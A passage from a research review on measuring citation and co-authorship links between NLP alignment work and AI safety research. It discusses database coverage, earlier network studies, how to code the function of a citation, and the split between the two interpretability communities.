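A paper cannot cite later work. If the papers on the safety list are generally newer than those on the NLP list, NLP authors have had less time to cite them, and the difference in dates will explain part of the gap in citation counts. The rewiring model should therefore reject any swap that makes a paper cite a later one. The relevant date is when a paper first became public, usually as a preprint, since the proceedings may follow many months later. To compare papers of different ages, one can count only the citations each received in its first two years and leave out papers less than two years old.

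Self-citation can bias the result in either direction. Most authors stay in one group, so citing their own work raises homophily. But somebody who moves from NLP to safety research, as Sam Bowman did, and keeps citing their earlier papers creates cross-citations that aren't evidence of the groups reading each other. The usual remedy is to repeat the count, excluding citations between papers that share an author.

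Identifying self-citations requires reliable author records, which the big databases don't always have. In *OpenAlex*, a study of the free bibliographic database of that name, Borrego and Urbano (2025) found the economist Claudia Goldin split into three authors. The database's standard version covers 271 million works. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found an OpenAlex author called Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, presumably because the record combines many people. Self-citations can be missed when one person's record is split, and citations between different people can be counted as self-citations when their records are merged. With two lists of about 500 papers, it is safer to compare the names printed on the papers and check the common ones by hand.

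Citations to reports from AI laboratories are hard to count because the reports often have no venue or DOI, and authors cite them in many different ways. It is also unclear which reports belong on the safety list, since an NLP paper may cite a company's report on a new model only to identify the model it used. The reports need their own label so that citations can be counted with and without them.

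### What the indexes cover

The ACL Anthology covers the NLP side very well. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) used a copy of its records from 24 June 2026, which listed 74,225 papers published since 2018, and extracted usable text from 74,029 of them. But the Anthology doesn't index citations, so counting them requires a separate source. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025), for instance, had to link Anthology papers to OpenAlex to find out how often others cited them.

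The alternative is to extract reference lists from the papers themselves, which works fairly well. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) did this with ACL papers and lost some references because the software couldn't match a citation in the text to its bibliography entry, and others because the entry had too little information to identify the work. Huang tried extraction on 489 ICLR papers and downloaded 99% of the files, but gave up because the extracted references still had to be matched to records.

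**Semantic Scholar.** Huang preferred Semantic Scholar to OpenAlex because it indexes arXiv preprints directly, which is important for safety research. However, its coverage looks worse for recent work. Huang found records for 98.8% of ICLR submissions from 2017 but only 70.9% of those from 2025. The missing submissions were mostly rejected papers that were never posted to arXiv, so coverage of published papers should be better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also found that every index it tried lagged on recent preprints, and that a few papers had no usable reference list. It excluded those few papers from the denominator when calculating percentages, and a citation study should do the same to avoid treating a missing reference list as zero citations.

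A citation database can have a paper's record but not its references. For *Crystal*, Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) looked up the papers that cite work from ACL 1996 and ACL 2000. Because of licensing restrictions, about 85% of the responses from Semantic Scholar's data service lacked reference details, leaving references for only 10,855 of the 69,989 citing papers. They then collected missing lists from Semantic Scholar's public website, which raised the number to 46,448, about two thirds of the total.

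That result is alarming, but the problem is probably smaller here, because Anthology papers carry an open licence and publishers' restrictions should also matter less for preprints. The service had also identified the 69,989 papers as citing ACL work, even when it withheld their references. So it makes sense to request both the references of each paper and the papers that cite it, and to combine the results.

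A more fundamental problem with OpenAlex, as Borrego and Urbano explain, is that it discards any reference to a work it does not index. The commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries. In one article they checked, OpenAlex listed five of the nine references. About 64% of its records show no references, though some of these records are for items such as library guides. They also cite a fairer comparison of 16.8 million recent publications found in all three databases, in which OpenAlex had 586 million references and the other two had about 725 million each.

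*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) also found that missing references are more common for less prestigious institutions and journals and for poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for prestige and journal impact, 57% had no recorded references. If the same holds for conference papers, OpenAlex will tend to miss more of the citations made by NLP authors at less famous universities than of those made by authors at well-known institutions.

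Citation counts can also be too low because OpenAlex treats a preprint and its published version as separate records. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with "Attention Is All You Need", which had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex. Anyone who looked up only one record of a famous RLHF paper could miss most of its citations.

It is unclear how many preprints OpenAlex has. Miura (2025), a user posting on the database's discussion list, calculated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, mostly from 2007 to 2021. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 98% of preprints from several servers (3,015,656 of 3,084,686). The two figures are hard to reconcile because arXiv is by far the largest of those servers, but they may come from different versions of the database. The only safe course is to look up every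 paper on the safety list in OpenAlex and publish the share found.

The database also changed a lot in November 2025, when it moved to a rebuilt system called Walden. OpenAlex's *walden rewrite launch* promises better references and 190 million new works. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies from before and after the move, for publications from 2018 to 2024. References in journal articles had increased by 8% for the publisher Elsevier and 15% for the engineering institute IEEE, but the number of records that OpenAlex classed as conference publications had fallen by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Some of these may have moved to another category, but a study that selected papers by this label would still have lost many of them between September and February without any change in the research. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026), which used a 2024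 copy, also found many conference names missing or muddled, and took its venues from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The Anthology can serve the same purpose for NLP papers. Haupka advises researchers to state which copy of OpenAlex they used, and a count would be hard to repeat without that information.

Google Scholar covers more than the other sources and combines versions of the same paper. But *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference that relied on it, warns that outsiders can't see how it indexes papers, that its counts change from one search to the next, and that its programming interface is unofficial. Google Scholar is reasonable for checking a few dozen important papers, but it is a poor basis for the whole count.

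### Forum posts and uneven gaps

No index handles forum posts well, because they have no DOI, seldom have a formal bibliography, and usually cite other work through ordinary links. A citation from an NLP paper to a LessWrong post is lost if OpenAlex has no record of the post, and a link from a LessWrong post to an NLP paper may never be recorded.

Citations in each direction have to be counted separately. One can find citations to posts by searching the full text of Anthology papers for the addresses of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The search should also include the titles of well-known posts, since a printed reference may contain the address only as a link. A program can find citations from posts by collecting their links to arXiv and Anthology pages. This is tedious but feasible, because there are only two main forums.

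How much gaps in a citation index affect the result depends on where they are. Suppose an index finds 90% of the citations to NLP papers in the invented example but only 60% of those to safety papers, whichever side the citing paper is on. The NLP papers' cross-citation rate drops from 10% to 6.9%, but the observed-to-expected ratio only falls from 0.56 to 0.54. The ratio changes little because the expected number of cross-citations falls along with the observed number.

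This does not hold when the gaps affect only one cell of the table. Suppose that safety researchers' forum posts contain another 500 links to safety work, none of them in any index. Including them raises the citations from safety to safety from 500 to 1,000, and the ratio from NLP to safety falls from 0.56 to 0.39. Leaving out the forums can therefore make the two groups look better connected than they are, because it removes links within the safety group. People usually suspect that missing data hides links between the groups instead.

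### Co-authorship as an alternative

Given the state of the citation data, one alternative is to count joint papers. Roytburg and Miller did this in their study of AI safety and AI ethics, for sensible reasons. People who write a paper together engage fully with each other's research. A citation is a noisier signal of what an author took from another work, and its direction complicates the analysis. Author names are also far easier to obtain than reference lists.

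There are practical drawbacks, though. Some researchers write only one paper on the subject, and Roytburg and Miller had to drop them to get a usable network, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors. Many forum posts have a single author, sometimes under a pseudonym. Authors who have published on both sides have to go in a mixed category, so the result depends on another choice of boundary.

The main objection to using co-authorship is that an NLP researcher can adopt a safety paper's method and run its tests without ever meeting the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network shows social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. Citations are better evidence of whether two groups draw on each other's work, despite their faults, and co-authorship is a useful second measure. Many cross-citations with few joint papers would suggest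 that the groups read each other's work but do their research separately, and a study of co-authorship alone would miss the reading.

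## What existing studies of the research network found

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of citations between NLP-venue alignment papers and safety-motivated papers. Roytburg and Miller studied AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but they counted joint papers and deliberately excluded citations. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless cites them for high "citation homophily" among these researchers.

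Two existing studies considered citation analysis but left it out. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post that classified 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences, lists citation networks as future work. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, examines co-authorship across 200 safety papers instead. The students explained in the comments that they couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also said that a citation may be approving or critical, which makes it harder to interpret than a joint paper, and that they were more interested in collaboration than in influence.

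The evidence therefore comes from neighbouring divides. How much of it carries over depends largely on where each study put the NLP alignment papers.

### The closest citation counts

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) comes closest to directly counting how often the two fields draw on each other. It uses citations to test whether research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics inform each other. A reward model scores a model's answers during training, while an evaluation metric scores them to tell developers how good the model is. The two do almost the same job but have different origins. Evaluation metrics come from an old NLP tradition of scoring machine translations and summaries, whereas RLHF, which uses reward models, began in game playing and robotics.

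Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on reward models and up to 300 on metrics for each year from 2021 to 2025, and looked up their references in Semantic Scholar. This gave about 10,000 citations per field per year. Gehrmann counted a cited paper as reward-model research if its title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", and as metrics research if either contained "metric" or "metrics". Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers.

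These are shares of all references, including those to papers in neither field. If we count only references to papers in the two fields, at most about 20% of those in reward-model papers (10 out of 50) are to the other field, but the share could be as high as 40% for metrics papers (10 out of 25). The separation is therefore much clearer for reward-model papers.

The keywords are crude. "Policy" matches much of reinforcement learning, which probably inflates the 40%. Many abstracts also mention a metric without being about metrics, so the true number of cross-citations may be even lower. Gehrmann didn't calculate how many cross-citations to expect by chance. In a second result, reward-model papers mostly cited work at machine-learning venues rather than NLP venues, while metrics papers spread their citations evenly. This result doesn't depend on keywords in the cited papers, but it leaves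 out preprints, and with them a lot of safety research.

Neither field matches alignment research at NLP conferences or AI safety research. NLP venues publish many papers on reward models, and most of those probably have no safety motive, but two core safety researchers, Christiano and Leike, helped develop the method. Gehrmann's result is at least suggestive, because research with roots in the safety community took up a problem that NLP had studied for years, and the two literatures hardly cited each other. Gehrmann also notes that the InstructGPT paper cites no earlier work on training text generators with reinforcement learning.

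Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, provides similar anecdotal evidence. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that when a newer community that took much of its inspiration from Anthropic's research began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering existing tools. Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saxon complained about people who study language models without engaging with the ACL literature. These complaints show that some NLP researchers felt ignored, but they can't show how common the problem was, because nobody collects posts about papers that cite earlier work properly.

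### How much NLP and machine learning cite each other anyway

A low citation rate between NLP and safety papers would mean little if NLP and the rest of machine learning rarely cited each other. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide a recent baseline in *How Does Research Evolve?* They collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 from NLP venues, computer vision conferences and NeurIPS, which they use to represent machine learning as a whole. Most of their analysis uses links that software inferred from the papers' text. As a check, they also extracted 138,049 actual citations between papers in the collection, using the 21,633 papers for which Semantic Scholar supplied references.

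In 2022–2024, NLP papers cited other NLP papers 1.99 times as often as expected, while NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers 0.38 times as often. The published ratios and group sizes imply that NLP papers cited NeurIPS papers a little over half as often as expected. With computer vision excluded, the cross-citation rate is about 16% for NLP papers and 19% for NeurIPS papers. The expected numbers, like those from a label shuffle, don't correct for how popular each group's papers are.

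Many peer-reviewed safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences. If those papers cited NLP alignment work at around 0.4 times the expected rate, measured in the same way, the gap would be about the same as the usual one between machine learning and NLP, and would not need an explanation specific to safety. It might still be disappointing, since papers on aligning language models have more reason to cite each other than randomly chosen papers do.

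*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, using 3.1 million citations from 76,745 papers in the ACL Anthology. The share of citations in Anthology papers that went to other Anthology papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. These figures are lower bounds on the share going to NLP research, because NLP papers published elsewhere count as outside work.

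Wahle and colleagues interpret the increase as the field turning inwards, but NLP was tiny in 1980 and there wasn't much of it to cite. Even in 2022, NLP papers made 40% of their citations to other NLP papers, which only matched the average for the 23 broad fields in the data.

They also calculated a diversity index:

diversity = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of citations that go to each field, so the index is the chance that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields. For the citations NLP papers make, it fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all fields rose by 0.08. This decline is almost irrelevant to safety research, because most technical safety papers belong to computer science, which already receives 81.8% of NLP's citations. If NLP researchers cited Anthropic instead of linguists, the index would fall further. The data also end in 2022, so they cover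 almost none of the NLP research that followed InstructGPT.

### Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-author links in their network stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

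The study also gives separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These are exactly consistent with the overall 83.1% if every counted author is classed as either a safety or an ethics researcher. In that case, random mixing would give about 51% instead of 83.1%, and the assortativity is roughly 0.66, which indicates strong separation.

The method itself produces some of the similarity between co-authors' labels, because an author's label depends on the keywords in that author's papers, and co-authors share papers. A purely "safety" author and a purely "ethics" author cannot have written a paper together in this dataset, because the joint paper would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other side. The links between the fields must therefore involve some of the 2,328 authors with mixed records, who make up half the network. Neither shuffling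 the authors' labels nor rewiring the network corrects for this, because both break the connection between the labels and the papers they came from.

Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids the problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper only by its own text. Its homophily is 71.2%, against about 52% by chance, and its assortativity is about 0.40. They attribute the lower figure to a few authors who connect papers from both fields. That may be right, but the labelling could also account for some of the difference. The divide between safety and ethics looks real in both networks, and 0.40 is probably the fairer measure of it.

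The claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people is weaker. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors:

| Share of chains running through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

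With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. So even when these researchers are divided into two arbitrary groups, most routes between the groups run through the same few prolific people. The 1.7-point difference between the real and shuffled labels is statistically significant but tiny. Roytburg and Miller also removed the 50 best-connected authors, after which the top 1% carried only 13.2% of the chains. They take this as a sign of fragility, but the figure was similar with shuffled labels, at 14.1%. Their abstract also attributes the result to 5% of papers, although the table is about authors.

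The five-step result is more reliable, but ethics research seems to be loosely connected in general, which accounts for some of its distance from safety. In a breakdown that the published version omits, chains of up to five steps connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a chain that short to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

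### Where the NLP alignment papers went

The main problem with Roytburg and Miller's evidence on the divide between NLP and safety is which papers they counted as safety. Their safety keywords include "human feedback", "jailbreaking", "truthfulness" and "guardrails". They instructed the language model that checked the matches to treat value alignment as part of AI safety. Their example in the instructions of a suitable safety paper was a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content, which could describe dozens of papers at any recent ACL conference.

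An ordinary NLP paper on RLHF that contains no ethics keyword therefore counts as pure safety, just like a paper on AI systems that deceive their developers. An NLP paper on gender bias counts as ethics. A paper on preference training that uses none of the keywords isn't in the data. This affects a large part of the study, since 2,156 of its 6,442 papers came from the ACL Anthology.

So the study can't detect a gap between NLP-venue alignment work and safety-motivated research. If researchers in the two areas wrote many papers together, those collaborations would mostly count as links within "safety" and raise the reported homophily. Silva and Oduro also group NLP venues with machine-learning venues as the "mainstream" conferences that publish most peer-reviewed technical safety work.

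The 2026 conference version of Roytburg and Miller's study has the same results as the earlier preprint. It leaves out the keyword lists but adds a link to the code and the filtered datasets, so somebody could relabel the papers by venue and safety motive and rerun the analysis in a few weeks. The new analysis would still cover only conference papers.

### Papers that mention the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field rather than who wrote them. They compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from a list of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field, and again on how far it combines the two fields'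 ideas. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement".

A paper can cite the other field and still count as disengaged, because a passing citation gets a 2 for engagement. The model recorded references to the other field in about 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers, and most of those papers are among the 95.4% classed as disengaged. A citation study would probably record many of them as links between the fields.

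Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores by hand for 272 papers, including all 172 that the model had not initially rated as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Because they had seen the model's reasons, the later figures are not independent evidence that the model was right. The check included only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers rated disengaged, so it could easily have missed some that deserved higher scores.

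After the check, 163 papers remained outside the disengaged category. Of these, 72 included concerns from both fields without discussing the other field's positions much, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to combine the two, and 32 mainly argued against the other field. Reward modelling came up in 10% of the disengaged papers, 25% of the 59 that tried to combine the fields, and 38% of the 32 critical ones. Robustness to attacks was a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers but none of the 59.

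Safety and ethics researchers thus seem to have the most contact over whose values a model should learn. This is also a major topic of alignment work at NLP venues, so NLP researchers are plausibly involved in some of that contact. But the study can't confirm this, because it didn't select any papers for being at NLP venues. Its scheme also lists learning from human feedback as a safety method, so an NLP paper on RLHF would again have been counted as safety research, if it was in the data at all.

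### Who takes part in safety research

Studies of safety research alone can show how closed the field is, but not how far it is from NLP. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them.

The network's connectedness is less remarkable than it sounds, because a single joint paper is enough to connect two otherwise separate clusters and the average paper in the collection has at least nine authors. The assortativity between institutions is more informative. It is 0.087, close to zero, which suggests that universities, companies and non-profits worked with their own type only slightly more than chance would predict. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading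 universities. Many of the people who connected the network had worked at more than one institution, often after moving between academia and industry in mid-career.

The collection is also small and hand-picked. The researchers wanted papers that people in the field regard as canonical, so they started with landmark papers and added others from forums, social media, searches and reading lists. One commenter noted that MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself. Famous papers probably have more authors and institutions than the typical forum post, so the field may be more fragmented than the collection suggests. The study also doesn't record which authors come from NLP, so a link between Anthropic and a university could involve a computational linguist or someone with no background in NLP.

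*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers far more papers. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The largest topics were interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457).

The post found that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available did, or about 16%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and only looked for organisations on its list. Even so, most of the recent growth in safety papers at these conferences has come from people outside the dedicated safety community. Some of them may well publish at NLP venues too, and could carry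 ideas between the NLP and safety communities even if the core members of each never read the other's papers. Nobody has checked whether they do, but the ACL Anthology could be searched for their names.

### Earlier maps of safety research

The older studies are now mainly of historical interest. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that safety research had increased significantly since 2015 and named value alignment as the most important long-term topic. It predates the use of RLHF as a standard way to train language models.

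Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* in 2022. The study searched a map of science that groups publications by their citation links, looking for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning covers methods for a system to learn what its objective should be, including from people.

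This design would work well for measuring how closely the two fields are connected. NLP papers on preference training and safety papers on reward learning would share a cluster only if citations connected them closely. Otherwise, the strength of the links between their clusters would show how far apart they were. But CSET's brief is older than most RLHF work at NLP venues, so someone would have to repeat the analysis with current data.

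The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later published broader figures from a similar map in *The state of global AI safety research*, which estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety research was evidently not ignored, but the averages don't show where the citations came from. ETO's clusters also include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which are standard topics in AI ethics and NLP. A famous article on fairness could have raised the average even if nobody cited work on the loss of control.

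### The studies compared

The table shows what each study measured and how far its result applies to NLP-venue alignment work and safety-motivated research.

| Study | Groups compared | Link measured | Bearing on the NLP–safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrmann | Reward-model and evaluation-metric papers | Citations | Closest available count; the groups only partly match |
| Muntakim and colleagues | NLP, NeurIPS and computer vision papers | Citations | Recent baseline for the distance between NLP and machine learning |
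| Wahle and colleagues | NLP and 23 broad fields | Citations | Baseline for NLP's self-citation up to 2022 |
| *Mechanistic?* | NLP and newer interpretability researchers | Public complaints about missing citations | Anecdotal; no estimate of how common the problem was |
| Roytburg and Miller | AI safety and AI ethics | Co-authorship | Hides the gap, because many NLP alignment papers count as safety |
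| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | AI safety and AI ethics | Discussion of the other field | Suggests that value alignment is a meeting point; NLP not separated |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Authors and institutions within AI safety | Co-authorship | Safety's best-known papers come from a well-connected network; NLP not separated |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Safety papers with and without ties to safety organisations | Affiliations and funding | Most recent authors are outside the core community; no NLP venues |
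| CSET | Clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Citations | Good design to repeat; too old for current NLP alignment work |
| ETO | AI safety and AI research in general | Citations received | Safety articles were well cited up to 2022; unclear by whom |

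## Reading the citations and explaining the missing ones

A citation count gives every reference the same weight. A paper that trains its model with a safety researcher's method adds one citation, and so does a paper that mentions the same work only in its opening sentence. Finding out what the two groups take from each other requires reading the sentences in which they cite each other.

### What citations do

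A citation's function is the purpose it serves in the citing paper. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) sorted citations in NLP papers into seven functions. Two people labelled each of 1,969 citations and then settled their disagreements.

| Function | What the citing authors do | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Give relevant information about the field | 1,021 |
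| Use | Use the cited work's data or methods | 365 |
| Comparison or contrast | Point out similarities or differences | 344 |
| Motivation | Show why a goal, method or dataset is needed | 98 |
| Future | Name the work as something to try later | 68 |
| Continuation | Build on their own earlier work | 51 |
| Extension | Extend somebody else's data or methods | 22 |

Jurgens and colleagues also judged only about a quarter of the citations essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution, including almost all the "use" citations and none of the background ones. These shares are approximate because they searched for extra examples of three rare functions (motivation, continuation and future work).

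Recent papers show a similar pattern. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the citations in 1,746 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL 2025. About 60% of the citations only mentioned the cited work. Another 21% drew support from its evidence or methods, and 19% contrasted it with the citing paper's own work. The model's labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers (kappa = 0.60).

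In the earlier invented example of citation counts, NLP papers made 400 citations to safety papers. If they had the mix that Liu and colleagues found, 240 would be passing mentions and only 84 would draw support from safety research. But the cross-citation rate would still be 10% if all 400 were passing mentions.

This problem is worse for famous papers. The works that authors merely mentioned had 670 citations on average, compared with 322 for the works they contrasted with their own. Many authors probably cite a paper as well known as InstructGPT only because they need a standard reference for RLHF.

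Liu and colleagues also hid the citing sentences and had six language models write replacements. The models cited more famous papers than the human authors had, chose work by people further from those authors' circle of collaborators, and were less critical of what they cited. If NLP researchers let language models draft their related-work sections, citations to famous safety papers could increase without anybody reading more safety research.

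### How to code them

The citation classes have to suit the question. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, used only "background", "uses" and "extends", which leaves no class for criticism. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) uses background, method and comparison of results, so a citation to an argument counts as background. Liu and colleagues' "supporting" class covers both adopting a method and agreeing with a claim.

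That last distinction matters here because an NLP paper could take RLHF from safety researchers and ignore their reasons for developing it, or accept their worries and use none of their methods. A study of the two groups should therefore use at least five classes: background, motivation, use (including extension), comparison and criticism.

Coders also need to see more than the citing sentence. In an example from Jurgens and colleagues, a paper about a dataset called BilderNetle describes ImageNet as a widely used image database and cites its paper. By itself, this sentence looks like a background citation. The sentence before it explains that BilderNetle links German nouns to ImageNet, so the paper builds on ImageNet. If a paper cites the same work several times, the coder can record the strongest function, since papers often mention a method in the introduction and use it later.

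Two people could code several hundred cross-citations by hand in about a week. Software is faster, but its output needs checking. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* tried several smaller tools with mixed success, then gave the full text of each paper to OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

Some differences between the groups will come from their publication formats. Jurgens and colleagues found that NLP conference papers contained proportionally more citations for comparison than workshop papers, which had more background citations. Unlike a forum post, a conference paper has to show that its method beats existing ones.

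A correctly coded citation can still misrepresent the cited work. Bowman gives an example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool many of the best reading-comprehension models, though not people, by adding distracting sentences to the passages. One of those models scored 39 on their harder test, and by 2019 a newer model had scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. A coder could correctly label such a citation "motivation" without noticing that it is misleading.

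### A few citations up close

The following examples show how the coding works. Because they are not a sample, they can't show how either group usually cites the other.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a small change to direct preference optimisation, which compares how strongly the new model prefers the better answer with how strongly a reference model does. When the reference model prefers the worse answer, the new model compares well too easily, so training can weaken too early. The change is to treat the reference model's preference as zero in those cases.

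The paper's first sentence states that aligning language models with human preferences and values is essential, and cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from Anthropic. This is a background citation, because replacing it with any of a dozen other references would not change the method.

Bowman cites the same Anthropic paper and four other works as examples of alignment research that is still exploratory. That is also background, but it comes in a discussion of catastrophic risk, so readers at least learn why the research exists. Bowman also argues that a small flaw in what a capable system learns about its objective could be catastrophic even if the intended objective was safe, and cites Hubinger and colleagues (2019), a standard reference for that worry. The argument would be hard to make without this citation, so "motivation" fits it better.

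*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, introduces several methods from NLP and neighbouring fields, including probes, which are small classifiers that test what information a model's internal activity contains. It presents these methods as possible substitutes, in some cases, for the safety community's own. "Comparison" is therefore a reasonable label for the discussion as a whole, though each citation in it still needs to be coded separately.

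### Whether the missing work is relevant

A citation can be missing because the other paper is not relevant, but people disagree about how often this is the reason. *Alignment Gaps*, a 2024 forum post, compares four topics in safety research with academic work and concludes that safety preprints often fail to cite highly relevant peer-reviewed papers.

The clearest example is debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges which gave the better information. Academics had already spent about two decades on formal models of such exchanges, with rules for who may make which claims, when they may make them, and what counts as winning. According to the post, the original preprint on debate doesn't mention this work. Other researchers have since used it to formalise debate.

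One commenter liked the post but thought it sometimes resembled asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite research on mice. A paper on interpreting deep neural networks, for example, doesn't have to discuss decision trees. The author replied that researchers needn't cite everything that is generally relevant, but should search for similar keywords and then do one of three things with closely related work:

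- mention it, so that others can explore the connection;
- mention it and explain why it doesn't apply;
- use it, or show which concrete problem it fails to solve.

The commenter is right about decision trees, but the objection is much weaker for debate, where the older research deals with nearly the same set-up. The author's remedy, a search for similar keywords, would miss many of the neglected papers because, according to the post, they don't use the usual alignment terms.

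*Alignment Gaps* is only indirect evidence about NLP. It describes itself as a quick survey, admits a bias towards formal methods, and mostly recommends research on logic, voting and interacting agents. Safety research is often closer to NLP than those topics are. *PIRA* (Findings of EACL, 2026) averages several reward scores for each answer, partly to reduce over-optimisation. Safety researchers worry about the same failure, because a capable system that exploits a flawed reward could do serious harm. If a paper like this cited no safety research on over-optimisation, irrelevance would be a poor explanation for the omission.

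### Two communities studying the same models

The best-documented case of missing citations between NLP and safety research is interpretability. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how two communities came to study the internals of language models separately. NLP researchers were publishing such analyses by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL added an interpretability track in 2020.

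The other community started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's internal algorithms from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. This direction was new in computer vision, but when the project turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers already had similar goals and methods. Many people joined because they were worried about AI risk, and the reading lists on language models in popular tutorials often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

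When the two communities met, they disagreed about who had found what first. One example is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. They also point out that newer work with probes has inherited problems that NLP researchers had already identified, such as a lack of evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds.

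Ignorance on both sides explains much of this. Many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic interpretability community existed, because until mid-2023 it mostly shared its work on forums, Discord and Slack. Differences in vocabulary added to the problem. Mechanistic researchers became enthusiastic about "sparse autoencoders", which break a model's activity down into simpler features, when NLP researchers had already worked on sparse representations for years. ACL's preprint rules, since relaxed, also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences.

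Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and someone from the other community might tell the story differently, though they credit the newcomers with making the field popular. They also note that many NLP researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic", so the label no longer reliably distinguishes the two communities.

The communities seem to have moved closer since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics such as Mor Geva, who has published at NLP conferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits NLP researchers with methods that are still widely used.

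*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) concludes that the clash led to a productive dialogue, though it gives little evidence for this. It also cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that both communities share the goal of AI safety, but Saphra and Wiegreffe say that worry about catastrophic risk sets many mechanistic researchers apart.

### Forum posts are hard to cite

Forum posts are hard to find and cite, as well as hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that research databases don't list much of the early mechanistic work because it appeared on blogs and forums. An NLP researcher who searches those databases will miss this work, and one who finds it another way may doubt that reviewers will accept a forum post as a source.

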